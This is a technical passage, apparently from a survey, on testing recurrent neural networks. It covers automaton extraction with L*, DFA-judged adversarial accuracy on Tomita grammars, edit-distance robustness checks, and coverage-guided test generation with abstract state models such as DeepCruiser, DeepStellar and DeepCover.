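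Two measures make such early stops less likely. The user supplies one accepted and one rejected word, and the program tries both on every hypothesis. The first split also cuts the state space along ten dimensions at once, which gives up to 1,024 regions. Each later split adds only one region, using a support vector machine (a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the vectors on either side) to draw the border.

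### An unbalanced word in the bracket network

Weiss and colleagues trained their balanced-bracket networks on words over an alphabet of 26 letters and two brackets. The GRU classified all 44,697 of its training words correctly, including words with brackets nested up to eleven deep. The first counterexamples only extended L*'s automaton to greater nesting depths, so the errors were the automaton's rather than the network's.

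The ninth of the ten counterexamples was an unbalanced word that the network accepts. Up to then, the searches for counterexamples had taken about 42 seconds in total. The third standard here is the definition of balanced brackets, and the network is wrong by that definition. L* doesn't use the definition, so it revised the hypothesis to match the network. The next automaton resembled one for balanced brackets but was no longer quite correct.

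For comparison, Weiss and colleagues replaced the search with random sampling, using up to 1,000 words of each length. In 400 seconds this produced two counterexamples for the GRU, `))` and `(()i)ma`, and no word that the network misclassified. Nested brackets are rare in random words. The probability that a random seven-symbol word consists of the brackets `(())`, in that order, and three letters in any position is about one in 22,000. The state-space search has an advantage because it extends only one word from each region. If an added letter leaves the network in the same region, the search doesn't go on to try all the other words that differ only in their letters.

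On easier languages, this advantage mostly disappears. In the longer version of their article, *Extracting Automata from RNNs using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss and colleagues report that random sampling recovered all seven Tomita grammars from their networks, though it took about ten seconds per grammar, compared with less than one second for the state-space search.

Other researchers search for disagreements differently. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud also partition the state space, but with hyperplanes (flat boundaries). In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues use the current model to choose test words instead of partitioning the state space. The learning algorithm also affects how many disagreements the search must find. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with an algorithm called KV, which needs n rounds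 to learn a DFA with n states. L* needs fewer rounds and depends less on testing.

### How often the network was at fault

Weiss and colleagues list the counterexamples for three more networks, with the network's answer and the correct one for each. All three networks had classified every training and test word correctly. The first is the email network from earlier sections. The second had to accept words that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, each at least once, with letters anywhere in between. The third had to accept simple lists in the JSON data format, such as `[S,N,0]`. The counts below leave out the valid example that the user supplied at the start.

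| Network | Counterexamples found | Network wrong | Automaton wrong | States in the last automaton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email addresses | 7 | 3 | 4 | 134 |
| Digits in order | 14 | 5 | 9 | 118 |
| JSON lists | 13 | 8 | 5 | 441 |

The network misclassified the word in 16 of the 34 disagreements. A user who did not know the three languages could not have told these 16 words from the other 18.

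The email network accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which has an @ sign. "5x.nem" also lacks a valid ending. "25.net" and "5x.nem" have six symbols, one fewer than the shortest valid address in the training set, so the network may have seen too few short examples. The JSON network accepted `[0,F`, a list with no closing bracket.

The digit network best shows what happens to an error during extraction. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the seven-state automaton for the intended language, so any later disagreement had to be a network error. After another 85 seconds, the search found "aca11", which the network accepts although it contains none of the digits 2 to 5. L* treated this word as an ordinary counterexample and revised the correct automaton to fit it. Of the next twelve counterexamples, eight were words that the network correctly rejected but the revised automaton accepted,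 because L* had generalised the error too far.

The run ended at its 400-second time limit with a 118-state automaton. It agreed with the network on every training word and on more than 99.9% of sampled words. It describes the network better than the seven-state automaton does, but is a worse standard for judging the network because L* built some of the network's errors into it.

An unusually large automaton can be a sign that the network has not learned its language. Every state that L* adds reflects a difference in how the network treats actual words, so extracting 118 states for a language that needs seven suggests that the network has learned something else. Weiss and colleagues found that whenever a network had failed to learn its language properly, extraction soon found several misclassified words and then timed out on a large automaton. But size is only a hint, since a user who doesn't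 know the language doesn't know how many states it needs.

### A DFA as the judge of small edits

To find adversarial inputs in the narrower sense, the tester has to know whether a small change to a word changes its correct label. A single symbol can decide a word's label, whereas people usually assume that a barely visible change to an image leaves its label the same. For example, the fifth Tomita grammar accepts only words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Inserting, deleting or replacing one symbol in an accepted word always produces a rejected word, so a network is correct to change its answer after such an edit.

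Wang and colleagues therefore let the true DFA of the grammar decide. They measure the size of a change by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. The test for one word x works as follows:

1. Choose a word x that the network and the DFA classify alike.
2. Generate the words within edit distance d of x.
3. Discard those that the DFA classifies differently from x, because their correct label has changed.
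4. Run the network on the rest. If it classifies any of them differently from x, it fails on x.

If the network fails on c of T words, its adversarial accuracy is 1 − c/T. (The published pseudocode divides by the word length instead of T. With 100 words of 200 symbols, the result could then never be below 0.5, but one of the reported values is 0.04, so the experiments must have used T.)

The experiments used d = 1 and the third, fourth and seventh Tomita grammars. In the other four, almost every edit turns an accepted word into a rejected one, which leaves too few edits to test. The third grammar restricts which runs of 0s may follow an odd run of 1s, the fourth forbids three 0s in a row, and the seventh accepts the words 0\*1\*0\*1\*. Wang and colleagues tested 100 accepted and 100 rejected words of 200 symbols each, and repeated this 30 times. They compared five architectures with about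 the same number of parameters. Two of these, the second-order RNN and the MI-RNN, multiply the input with the state instead of adding them.

| Grammar and words | Second-order | MI-RNN | Elman | GRU | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, accepted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4, accepted and rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
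| 7, accepted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 7, rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Elman network is the clear exception, since for 96% of the accepted words of grammar 3, at least one harmless edit made it reject the word. The other differences are at most four percentage points. The 30 repetitions drew new words but apparently did not retrain the networks, so differences this small could come from a single training run rather than the architecture.

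The figure for the Elman network may also reflect word length more than the edits. A binary word of 200 symbols has at most 602 neighbours at edit distance one, and the network fails if it misclassifies even one. Suppose 300 neighbours keep their label and the network misclassifies 1% of such words, independently. The probability that it classifies all 300 correctly is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An ordinary error rate of about 1% on long words could therefore produce an adversarial accuracy close to the 4% reported. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the network's failure to generalise to long words. Measuring its ordinary error rate on accepted words of 200 symbols would show whether the edits cause additional errors.

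Because a word has few neighbours at distance one, the tester can run the network on all of them and get an exact result for that word instead of a statistical one. This soon becomes impractical at larger distances.

### Replacing the true DFA with an extracted one

Outside benchmarks, the true DFA is usually unknown. Wang and colleagues suggest using an automaton extracted from the network instead, since some architectures yield the correct automaton fairly reliably. They extracted the correct one from second-order networks in 75% of attempts on average, ranging from 50% for grammar 3 to 100% for grammar 1. Only the second-order RNN and the MI-RNN yielded correct automata for grammars 5 and 6.

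Using the extracted automaton H as the judge has a basic flaw, because H can reproduce the network's mistakes. If a harmless edit makes both the network and H change their answers, step 3 discards the edited word as one whose correct label has changed. If H matches the network exactly, step 3 discards every word on which the network changes its answer, so the network's adversarial accuracy is 100% however many mistakes it makes. The test therefore measures H's fidelity, or how well it matches the network. Wang and colleagues note this too, but they still propose extracted automata as substitutes for the true one.

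An automaton that matches the network poorly causes the opposite problem. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped four training labels before training the networks. The MI-RNN for grammar 7 still classified about 99% of the test words correctly, but its extracted automaton agreed with it on only 40%. A tester who trusted this automaton would conclude that the network had misclassified 60% of the test words, when it had misclassified only about 1%.

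An extracted automaton is useful for checking a network only if it has captured the rule without the network's errors. In a 2017 study, Wang and colleagues trained networks on grammar 4 for 40 to 70 passes through the data. These networks classified all short test words correctly, but fewer than 1% of words with 200 symbols. The automata extracted from them classified all the long words correctly. (The table's caption labels these figures as errors, but in the text 1.0 means perfect accuracy.) Nearly every random word of that length contains three 0s in a row, which grammar 4 forbids, so the networks were accepting words that they should have rejected. Comparing the networks with their own automata would have exposed this.

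The extraction method probably explains the difference from the digit network. Wang and colleagues clustered state vectors recorded on short words, where the network made no mistakes, and the automaton applied the same transitions to words of any length. L* with a good search instead looks for words on which the network and the current automaton disagree, then uses them to refine the automaton. The resulting automata are better substitutes for the network in verification but less useful for detecting its mistakes.

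*Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2022) defines three ways to disturb a DFA: flipping its answer on random words, changing random letters before it reads a word, and combining it with a counter that follows a fixed rule. A small automaton can't reproduce flips that have no pattern, but it may reproduce part of a fixed rule. Extraction is therefore most likely to copy systematic errors, which are also the easiest for an attacker to reuse.

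In practice, the best reference for judging disagreements may be one of the early hypotheses. A user can read a seven-state automaton, recognise "the digits 1 to 5 in order" and decide that this is the intended rule. That decision provides the third standard, and the user can keep this automaton as the reference while L* continues revising its own copy.

### Certifying all words within r edits

Khmelnitsky and colleagues check the words near a given word with an automaton that accepts every word within a chosen distance r of it. For Hamming distance, which counts replaced symbols in words of equal length, each state records how many symbols the automaton has read and how many of them differed from the original word. The automaton rejects a word as soon as it has more than r differences, or if its length is wrong. In the earlier example of a 50-letter word with up to five letters changed,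 an automaton with fewer than 300 states accepts all 2,369,936 words in the neighbourhood. Similar automata exist for edit distance.

The property-directed method can then check robustness as an inclusion. If the network rejects the original word, the specification allows every word except those in the neighbourhood. If it accepts the original word, the program inverts the network's answers and checks the same inclusion. Any word in the neighbourhood that the network classifies differently from the original is an adversarial example.

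This method assumes that every word in the neighbourhood should have the same label as the original, with no separate check, so the user must choose a distance that makes this true. Khmelnitsky and colleagues did this for four languages. The first contains all words of even length, so replacing symbols, which preserves length, never changes a word's label. The second contains words that begin and end with c and have only a's and b's in between, and its distance is finite only between words of the language. Taken literally, this leaves a rejected word with no neighbours, so checking its surroundings is trivial. The other two languages describe a communication protocol and an online shop. For these, they added a dummy symbol that never changes the state of the true automaton, and measured distance by the number of dummies inserted.

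The experiment used 100 accepted and 100 rejected words for each language, with lengths mostly between 50 and 500, distances from 1 to 5, and ε = γ = 0.01. It compared the property-directed method with two kinds of random testing, one that changes the original word at random and one that draws words from the neighbourhood automaton. The average times are for the two simple languages, even-length words and words between two c's.

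| Method | Average time |
| --- | --- |
| Property-directed | 15.7 s |
| Random changes to the word | 24.0 s |
| Words drawn from the neighbourhood automaton | 32.5 s |

On the protocol and the shop, the property-directed method usually took 10 to 20 seconds regardless of word length, while random testing took longer on longer words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues conclude that combining an extracted automaton with statistical checks is more efficient than using statistical checks alone.

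The sample sizes may account for much of the difference. The researchers say they used the formula that gives smaller samples in the two methods that extract automata, but they don't mention it for random testing. If random testing still used the Hoeffding formula, it needed 26,492 words per check at these settings, although 461 words without a failure are enough for the same bound. With 461 words, the first kind of random testing would have taken about 0.4 seconds instead of 24.

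The methods may also give different guarantees. The published property-directed procedure draws its test words from all words over the alphabet. So few of these are in the neighbourhood of the 50-letter word that a test of several hundred words would almost certainly include none of its neighbours. If the experiments followed this procedure, the verdict "robust" means that the extracted automaton is robust and that the network resembles it on ordinary words. This is weak evidence about how the network behaves in that neighbourhood, where an attacker would look for exceptions.

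Random testing within the neighbourhood avoids this problem, but it only bounds the error rate, and an attacker needs just one adversarial example. If the tester draws the 2,369,936 words with equal probability, an error rate just under 1% still allows more than 23,000 adversarial examples.

All the networks had reached 100% accuracy, and all three methods classified them as robust, so the study doesn't show whether any of the methods can find an attack or how often each would miss one. The Elman network for the third Tomita grammar would be a harder test, because most of the accepted words tested had an adversarial neighbour one edit away. Combining the neighbourhood automaton with the grammar's DFA would keep only the neighbours whose correct label is the same as the original word's. Testing the network on all of them would then show how many attacks each method had missed.

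## How does an abstract state model guide the generation of tests?

A grammar's DFA can determine the correct label for a binary word after a small edit, but nobody has such an automaton for spoken English. A speech recogniser takes a stream of numbers and outputs a sentence, so L* has no finite alphabet to work with, and there is usually no specification to check. Developers can still test the recogniser on recordings, but they need a way to choose recordings and measure how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised.

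An abstract state model is a transition graph built from state vectors recorded on the training data. Every test runs on the network itself, and the graph only shows which kinds of internal behaviour the tests have triggered. An extracted automaton, by contrast, is used in place of the network.

Measures designed for networks without recurrence are poor guides for testing recurrent ones. One such measure is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tried it in *RNN-Test* on a language model with two recurrent layers and ten time steps, treating the network's output at each layer and step as one neuron. That gave only 20 neurons, and at most four inputs were enough for 100% coverage.

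### From state vectors to a grid

In *Deep Cruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) built an abstract state model for DeepSpeech 0.3.0, an open-source speech recogniser from Mozilla. Its LSTM has a state vector of 2,048 numbers. They ran the network on a random 20% of its training data and stored the vector after every step, about 90 billion numbers in total.

With ten intervals per dimension, a grid like that of Omlin and Giles would have 10²⁰⁴⁸ cells for this network. The DeepCruiser tool therefore starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the recorded vectors vary most. It keeps the first k directions, called components, and ignores all differences along the others. It then cuts each of the k axes into m equal intervals between the lowest and highest recorded values. If these are lb and ub, interval i (counting from zero) runs from

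lb + i·(ub − lb)/m to lb + (i + 1)·(ub − lb)/m.

The result is a grid of mᵏ cells. Each cell that contains at least one recorded vector becomes an abstract state. With k = 3, the speech recogniser's model had these sizes:

| m | Cells in the grid | Abstract states | Share of cells occupied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 | 55% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 | 41% |
| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 | 32% |
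| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 | 26% |

*DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) used the same kind of grid for four networks. For this speech recogniser, it reports a different number of states at m = 10 (533) but the same number at m = 20 (3,291), so one of the two figures for m = 10 may be a misprint.

Du and colleagues tested how fine the grid should be by making 100 slightly altered versions of each of 100 recordings. They used the Jaccard index to compare the cells that each version visited with those that its original visited. The index is the number of cells that both visit divided by the number that at least one visits. At m = 10, more than 90% of the versions scored 0.3 or higher, and over 5% scored at least 0.9. At m = 100, more than 85% scored 0.1 or lower, although the changes were small.

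A coarse grid can thus miss differences between recordings, while a very fine one makes similar recordings look unrelated. The finest DeepStellar grid for a small LSTM that reads handwritten digits had 194,765 states and 213,978 transitions, or about 1.1 transitions per state, so it was little more than a list of the recorded runs.

DeepStellar also uses the Jaccard index to detect adversarial recordings while the recogniser is in use. A text-to-speech program converts the recogniser's transcript back into speech, and DeepStellar compares the cells visited by this synthetic recording with those visited by the original. If the two sets of cells differ a lot, the original may be an attack.

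### Counting transitions

Suppose k = 2 and m = 3, and the training data occupy the cells A to E. The cells in brackets are empty.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | (I) | (H) | E |
| Middle | (G) | C | D |
| Bottom | A | B | (F) |

There are three training runs: A B C D E, A B C C D and A B D E. An abstract transition leads from one state to another if at least one recorded step does. This gives six transitions: A→B, B→C, B→D, C→C, C→D and D→E.

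DeepStellar estimates the probability of a transition as its share of all recorded steps out of the same state. Two of the three steps out of B lead to C, so B→C has probability 2/3 and B→D has 1/3. Similarly, C→D has 2/3 and C→C has 1/3. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

DeepCruiser also groups the input vectors into classes, in the same way as the state vectors, and computes separate transition probabilities for each pair of state and input class. This makes the model a Markov decision process. If B received an input of class x in the first two runs and of class y in the third, then B leads to C with probability 1 on x and to D with probability 1 on y.

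### What the model leaves out

The graph allows runs that nobody recorded, such as A B C C C D E, so Du and colleagues say that the model over-approximates the observed traces (the recorded runs). It does not over-approximate the network itself, because a new run might take the network from B to F, a state the model doesn't include. The network may therefore reach a dangerous state even if no path in the graph leads there.

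The graph can also contain paths that the network cannot follow. For example, a run may stay in C once but reach a vector from which it cannot stay there again, even though the graph allows it. A model that covered the network would have to enclose every vector that any input can produce, and recorded runs alone can't ensure that.

The gaps in the model are useful for testing. If a recording takes the network into an empty cell, the network's state differs from any in the recorded training runs, and the developer may want to look more closely at similar recordings.

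### Measuring coverage

Let S_M and δ_M be the states and transitions that the training runs visit, and S_T and δ_T those that the tests visit. Suppose there are two tests, A B C D and A B F D.

Basic state coverage is the share of training states that the tests reach:

BSCov = |S_T ∩ S_M| / |S_M|.

The tests reach A, B, C and D but not E, so the coverage is 4/5.

Boundary coverage measures how well the tests explore the empty cells near the training states. The distance between two cells is the sum of the differences between their positions on each axis. If Rᵢ is the set of empty cells whose nearest training state is i steps away, the n-step boundary coverage is

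n-SBCov = |S_T ∩ (R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ)| / |R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ|.

DeepCruiser uses k for both n and the number of components. F, G and H are one step away from a training state, and I is two steps away. The tests reach only F, so one-step coverage is 1/3 and two-step coverage is 1/4. The definition can also include cells beyond the range of the training data. R₁ would then have nine cells instead of three, and one-step coverage would fall to 1/9.

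Basic transition coverage compares transitions instead of states:

BTCov = |δ_T ∩ δ_M| / |δ_M|.

The tests cover three of the six transitions seen in training (A→B, B→C and C→D), so the coverage is 1/2. The transitions B→F and F→D don't count because they never occurred in training.

The tool built the model from the training runs, so those runs score 100% on both basic measures and 0% on boundary coverage. A high basic score therefore means the tests produce most of the behaviour seen in training. To go beyond that behaviour, a test set also needs boundary coverage.

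The scores also depend on the grid. With 100 seed recordings, basic state coverage was 26.1% at m = 10 and 5.5% at m = 100. A target such as "90% coverage" is therefore meaningless without the values of k and m.

### Taking inputs and frequencies into account

DeepCruiser has two further measures that use the input classes. Let X_M(s) and X_T(s) be the classes that the network received in state s during training and testing. Input space coverage is

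ISCov = Σ |X_T(s)| / Σ |X_M(s)|,

where the upper sum runs over the training states that the tests reach and the lower sum over all training states. Suppose every input in the example has class x, except that B received y in the third training run and in the second test. Training then produced five pairs of state and input class: one each for A, C and D, and two for B. E has none because the runs end there. The tests produce four pairs, so the coverage is 4/5. The formula also counts classes that the tests bring to a state for the first time, so the result can exceed 1.

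Weighted input coverage also considers where each input leads. For every pair of state and class that occurs in both training and testing, it adds up the training probabilities of the transitions that the tests take from that state, and divides the total by the same lower sum:

WICov = Σ_s Σ_x Σ_s′ Pr_x(s, s′) / Σ |X_M(s)|.

In the example, the pairs (A, x) and (B, x) contribute 1 each, and (C, x) contributes 2/3 because the tests take C→D but not C→C. The pair (B, y) contributes nothing, since y led to D in training and to F in the test. The coverage is (1 + 1 + 2/3)/5, or about 53%.

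DeepStellar replaces these two measures with weighted versions of state and transition coverage. By default, a state's weight is the share of distinct recorded vectors it contains, and a transition's weight is its probability. In the example, the tests cover transitions with a total weight of 1 + 2/3 + 2/3, out of 4 for all transitions, so the weighted transition coverage is 7/12.

Because these weights favour common behaviour, Du and colleagues also tried reversed weights that favour rare states and transitions. In their published results, however, transition coverage with reversed weights is always within one percentage point of basic transition coverage, so it adds almost no information.

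### The test loop

DeepCruiser starts from a queue of seed recordings and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a recording from the queue.
2. Choose at random a change that should not alter the words, such as adding background noise, and choose its strength.
3. Run the network on the changed recording and store the state vectors.
4. If the transcript differs too much from the expected one, save the recording as a failure.
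5. Otherwise, find the cells that the vectors fall into. If the recording increases coverage, add it to the queue.

Suppose a seed is a recording of "turn on the light". When the tool adds some noise, the network still transcribes the recording correctly but visits a cell that no earlier recording has reached, so the tool adds the noisy version to the queue. Later, the tool picks the noisy version and raises its pitch. The network now transcribes it as "turn on the night", and the tool saves the recording as a failure. Either change alone might not have caused the error, and the tool combined them only because the noisy version had increased coverage.

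In 12 hours, this loop raised basic state coverage at m = 10 from 26.1% to 43.2%, but higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean more faults. DeepStellar uses almost the same loop but makes several changed versions at a time.

### The expected answer without a new label

Nobody has transcribed the changed recordings, so the loop takes the expected answer from the seed. If a change leaves the words intact, the transcript should stay the same. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It replaces the DFA that served as an independent standard for the Tomita grammars.

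DeepCruiser can change a seed recording in eight ways. It can add white noise, shift the pitch, change the speed or volume, remove silence at either end, reduce the contrast between loud and quiet sounds, or filter out high or low frequencies. Several harmless changes in a row can make speech unintelligible, so the tool alters the volume, speed and clarity of a seed at most once each.

The tool compares transcripts by word error rate, the number of inserted, deleted and replaced words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In the example, one of four words is wrong, so the rate is 25%. The recording counts as a failure if the rate exceeds a threshold that the tester chooses.

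For their experiments, Du and colleagues chose seeds that the network had transcribed without errors. A tester without correct transcripts could compare the network's transcript of each changed version with its transcript of the seed, but would miss any mistake that appears in both.

The method can also report false alarms if a change makes the words hard for people to understand. Du and colleagues kept the changes small and checked by hand that the seeds were clear, but they acknowledge that low-quality recordings can still cause false alarms. Asking people to transcribe a sample of the reported failures would show how common false alarms are.

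A different domain needs different changes. For the image networks, DeepStellar adjusts brightness and contrast, or moves, scales and rotates the digits slightly.

### Clusters instead of grid cells

Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) argue in *DeepCover* that a fixed grid with PCA can lose patterns in the state vectors. Their tool groups the vectors with k-means instead, so the abstract states follow the distribution of the data.

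K-means assigns every vector to a cluster, however far away it is, so the tool needs a rule for recognising new behaviour. For a cluster at the edge of the data, the rule sets a limit equal to the largest distance from the cluster's centre to its border with a neighbouring cluster. If a test vector in such a cluster is further from the centre than this limit, the tool creates a new state for it.

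To choose the number of clusters, Golshanrad and Faghih look at the last vector of each training run, from which the network computes its answer. Purity is the share of these vectors whose predicted label is the most common one in their cluster. Richness is the average number of final vectors per cluster, not counting clusters without any. The two combine into one score:

goodness = purity¹⁰ × richness.

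For an LSTM trained on spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop", DeepCover produced 25 states with a goodness of 129, while the DeepStellar grid had 187,660 states and a goodness of 1.2. The score favours small models such as DeepCover's because richness falls as the number of clusters with final vectors rises, but a finer model may be better at telling tests apart.

The grids were also not always well tuned, although Golshanrad and Faghih say they used the best settings for each method. For a GRU trained on handwritten digits, the DeepStellar grid had seven states, a purity of 19% and a richness of 15,000, which gives a goodness of about 0.001. A grid fine enough to put every final vector in its own cell would have a purity and richness of 1, and so a goodness of 1.

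DeepCover's six coverage criteria use only the cluster where a run ends and, in some cases, the label the network predicts. In an example where A to E are clusters, the training runs that end in E are labeled "yes", and the one that ends in D is labeled "no". Both tests end in D, one labeled "no" and the other "yes".

| Criterion | What it measures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic final state | share of the clusters where training runs end that are also the end of a test | 1/2 |
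| New final state | share of the remaining training clusters in which a test ends | 0/3 |
| Out-of-boundary final state | number of new states in which a test ends | 0 |
| Basic label and final state | share of the training pairs of label and cluster that the tests reproduce | 1/2 |
| Weighted basic label and final state | the same share, with each pair weighted by its number W of training runs | 1/3 |
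| Weighted label and final state | sum of 1/(W + 1) over all pairs in the tests | 1.5 |

The last criterion has no upper limit and gives the most weight to pairs that never occurred in training. Here the pair of "yes" and D contributes 1, while the familiar pair of "no" and D contributes 1/2. A test that ends in a familiar cluster with an unfamiliar label may plausibly reveal a mistake.

None of the six criteria measures how the network reached the final cluster. This suits classifiers that give one answer at the end, including both kinds that Golshanrad and Faghih tested. It is less suitable for a speech recogniser like DeepSpeech, because an error in the middle of a sentence may not show up in the last vector.

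Abstract state models were once limited to recurrent networks, but *LUNA* (2023) applies them to large language models. It also describes Marble, a successor to DeepStellar that uses a probabilistic model to study the adversarial robustness of RNNs.

### Coverage without an automaton

Two tools from 2019 measure coverage directly on the network's internal values, without building a graph. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *testRNN*, designed three measures for LSTMs. Their cell coverage looks for large changes from one time step to the next. Let ξₜ⁺ be the sum of all positive entries of the state vector at step t, and ξₜ⁻ the sum of all negative ones. The size of the change is

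Δξₜ = |ξₜ⁺ − ξₜ₋₁⁺| + |ξₜ⁻ − ξₜ₋₁⁻|.

A test covers step t if Δξₜ exceeds a threshold that the user sets. If the vector changes from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to (0.9, −0.6, 0.3), the positive sum rises from 0.6 to 1.2 and the negative sum falls from −0.2 to −0.6, so Δξₜ is 1.0. If the first and third entries had swapped values and nothing else had changed, Δξₜ would be zero, even though the network's state had changed.

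Gate coverage works the same way but uses the average value of the LSTM's forget gate, which controls how much of the old memory the network keeps. Sequence coverage turns the positive or negative sums over several steps into a string of symbols and counts how many of the possible strings occur. With two symbols and six steps, there are 64 possible strings. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes a later version of the tool with four measures: one for behaviour over time, one for changes in a single step and two for gate values.

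In an experiment with an LSTM that reads images of digits row by row, testRNN's cell coverage had only 28 items, one for each row. An abstract state model of a similar network can have thousands of states. However, testRNN needs no grid or clusters, and its results are easy to relate to a position in the input.

The tool also identifies failures differently. It accepts a changed input only if that input lies within a chosen distance of the seed, and counts it as adversarial if the network misclassifies it. This works reasonably well for images, but the changes available for text include deleting random words, and deleting "not" from a film review can reverse its correct label even if the distance is small.

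testRNN measures its tests by coverage and can use coverage to decide when to stop, but it doesn't change inputs with the aim of increasing coverage. Huang and colleagues designed it this way so that it would not simply produce inputs that score well.

RNN-Test takes the opposite approach and changes inputs specifically to increase coverage. Its hidden state coverage counts an entry of a state vector as covered if it is the largest in its vector. For a batch of inputs, let H be the set of all entries at every step, in every layer and for every input. Then

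HS_C = |{e : e is the largest entry of its vector}| / |H|.

Each vector normally has one largest entry, so a single batch always gives 1/E, where E is the length of the vector. The measure is informative only if the tool tracks the covered entries over many batches. A second measure, for LSTMs only, divides the possible values of the memory cells into five ranges and calculates the share of cells that reach each range.

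To generate a test, RNN-Test selects entries that are close to being covered and calculates how a small change in the input would increase them. It combines this with a second aim, which is to disturb the usual relationship between successive states. For one time step t, the program tries to increase

hₜ₋₁ + cₜ − hₜ,

where h is the state vector and c the LSTM's memory. A high hₜ₋₁ or cₜ normally goes together with a high hₜ, so raising the first two while lowering the third pushes the network towards unusual behaviour. For text, the program moves the chosen word's vector in the calculated direction until the nearest word in the vocabulary is a different one, and uses that word instead.

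Guo and colleagues measure failure by how much the network's performance drops, for instance by a higher word error rate, because many of the tasks they tested have no class labels. This measure has the same weakness as the other tools, because a different output may be correct if the new word changes the meaning of the sentence.

A grid gives no such direction for changing an input. A small change usually leaves every state vector in its cell, so coverage stays the same and doesn't show whether the change brought a vector closer to a new cell. DeepCruiser and DeepStellar therefore have to make random changes and then check which ones increased coverage.

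## Does covering more of the abstract model find more faults?

DeepCruiser keeps an altered recording for further changes only if the recording increases coverage. This rule is useful if it leads to more transcription errors than the same changes would produce without it. Du and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for the rule, but they never ran the tool without it.

### What DeepCruiser measured

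In the first experiment, Du and colleagues plotted word error rate against the Jaccard index for 10,000 altered versions of 100 recordings that the network had transcribed perfectly. When a version had more errors, its cells tended to overlap less with those of the original recording, and the pattern was clearer on finer grids. Du and colleagues call this a strong correlation but give no coefficient.

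The Jaccard index compares a recording with its own seed, whereas coverage is measured over the whole test set. A version can therefore have low overlap with its seed without increasing coverage, if other tests have already reached the cells it visits. Some association between low overlap and a changed transcript was also to be expected, because the network computes the transcript from its state vectors. A different transcript requires different vectors somewhere, and on a fine grid these will often fall into different cells.

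The second experiment ran the tool for 12 hours from 100 seeds. The last column follows from the size of each model.

| m | Coverage of the seeds | Coverage after 12 hours | Gain in percentage points | Newly visited states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26.1% | 43.2% | 17.1 | about 95 |
| 20 | 20.1% | 40.5% | 20.4 | about 670 |
| 50 | 12.3% | 36.2% | 23.9 | about 9,700 |
| 100 | 5.5% | 28.4% | 22.9 | about 60,000 |

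The tool's coverage gains, measured in percentage points, are fairly similar on fine and coarse grids. Du and colleagues conclude that the tool is more effective on finer grids, based on relative gains of 416% on the finest grid and 65.5% on the coarsest. The relative gains are larger on fine grids because coverage starts lower there.

The generated recordings also had a higher average word error rate on finer grids. Du and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of states visited, but the queue could also explain it. On a fine grid, even a small change usually leads to a new cell, so the tool puts more altered recordings back in the queue and alters them again, which makes them harder to transcribe. Allowing only one change each to volume, speed and clarity reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. An average error rate also doesn't measure how many different faults the tool found.

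### Distortion can raise both coverage and errors

Louder noise pushes the state vectors further from their usual path, and it also makes words harder to recognise. Coverage and errors can therefore rise together even if reaching new cells does nothing to expose faults. Suppose a tester makes 100 versions with faint noise and 100 with loud noise:

| Noise | Versions that reach a new cell | Error rate among these | Error rate among the others |
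| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faint | 10 of 100 | 5% | 5% |
| Loud | 80 of 100 | 40% | 40% |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 36% | 11% |

At either noise level, versions that reach a new cell fail no more often than the others. When the data from both levels are combined, they fail three times as often, because most of them have the higher noise level.

A fair control would be the same tool with random choice in place of the coverage rule. It would use the same seeds and range of changes, and run the network on equally many recordings. It would also have to return altered recordings to the queue as often as the guided tool does, since otherwise the guided recordings would accumulate more changes. The tester could then run both tools several times and compare how many different faults each finds at each level of distortion. A further comparison with equal computing time would show whether guidance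 is worth the extra computation needed to work out which cells each recording visits.

### More errors, but larger changes

The early version of testRNN deliberately avoided changing inputs to raise coverage. *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) adds a search that does. It begins with random changes. When these no longer help, the tool picks an uncovered item and the test that comes closest to covering it. It makes several random changes to that test, keeps the best few of the old and new versions, and repeats this until it covers the item or reaches a limit. For example, if covering a time step requires a normalised state change of 0.6 and the best test reaches 0.5, the tool favours versions that get closer to 0.6.

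Guo and colleagues quote testRNN's results for both kinds of search on a network that reads handwritten digits:

| Search | Tests | Misclassified | Average size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2,000 | 26 (1.3%) | 1.05 |
| Aimed at coverage | 2,000 | 63 (3.15%) | 4.03 |

The targeted search found 2.4 times as many errors, but its changes to the inputs were almost four times as large. Each round builds on inputs that earlier rounds changed, so the changes can add up. The budgets may also differ, because in the published algorithm the targeted search tries many versions and returns only one as a test. These figures therefore can't separate the effect of coverage from that of distortion.

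Huang and colleagues do not claim that coverage should correlate strongly with adversarial inputs. They want tests that are varied and stay close to realistic data, so that developers find several kinds of fault instead of many examples of one. To measure variety, they compare the directions in which the tests x₁, …, xₙ differ from their seed x₀:

Diversity = −(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ − x₀, xⱼ − x₀).

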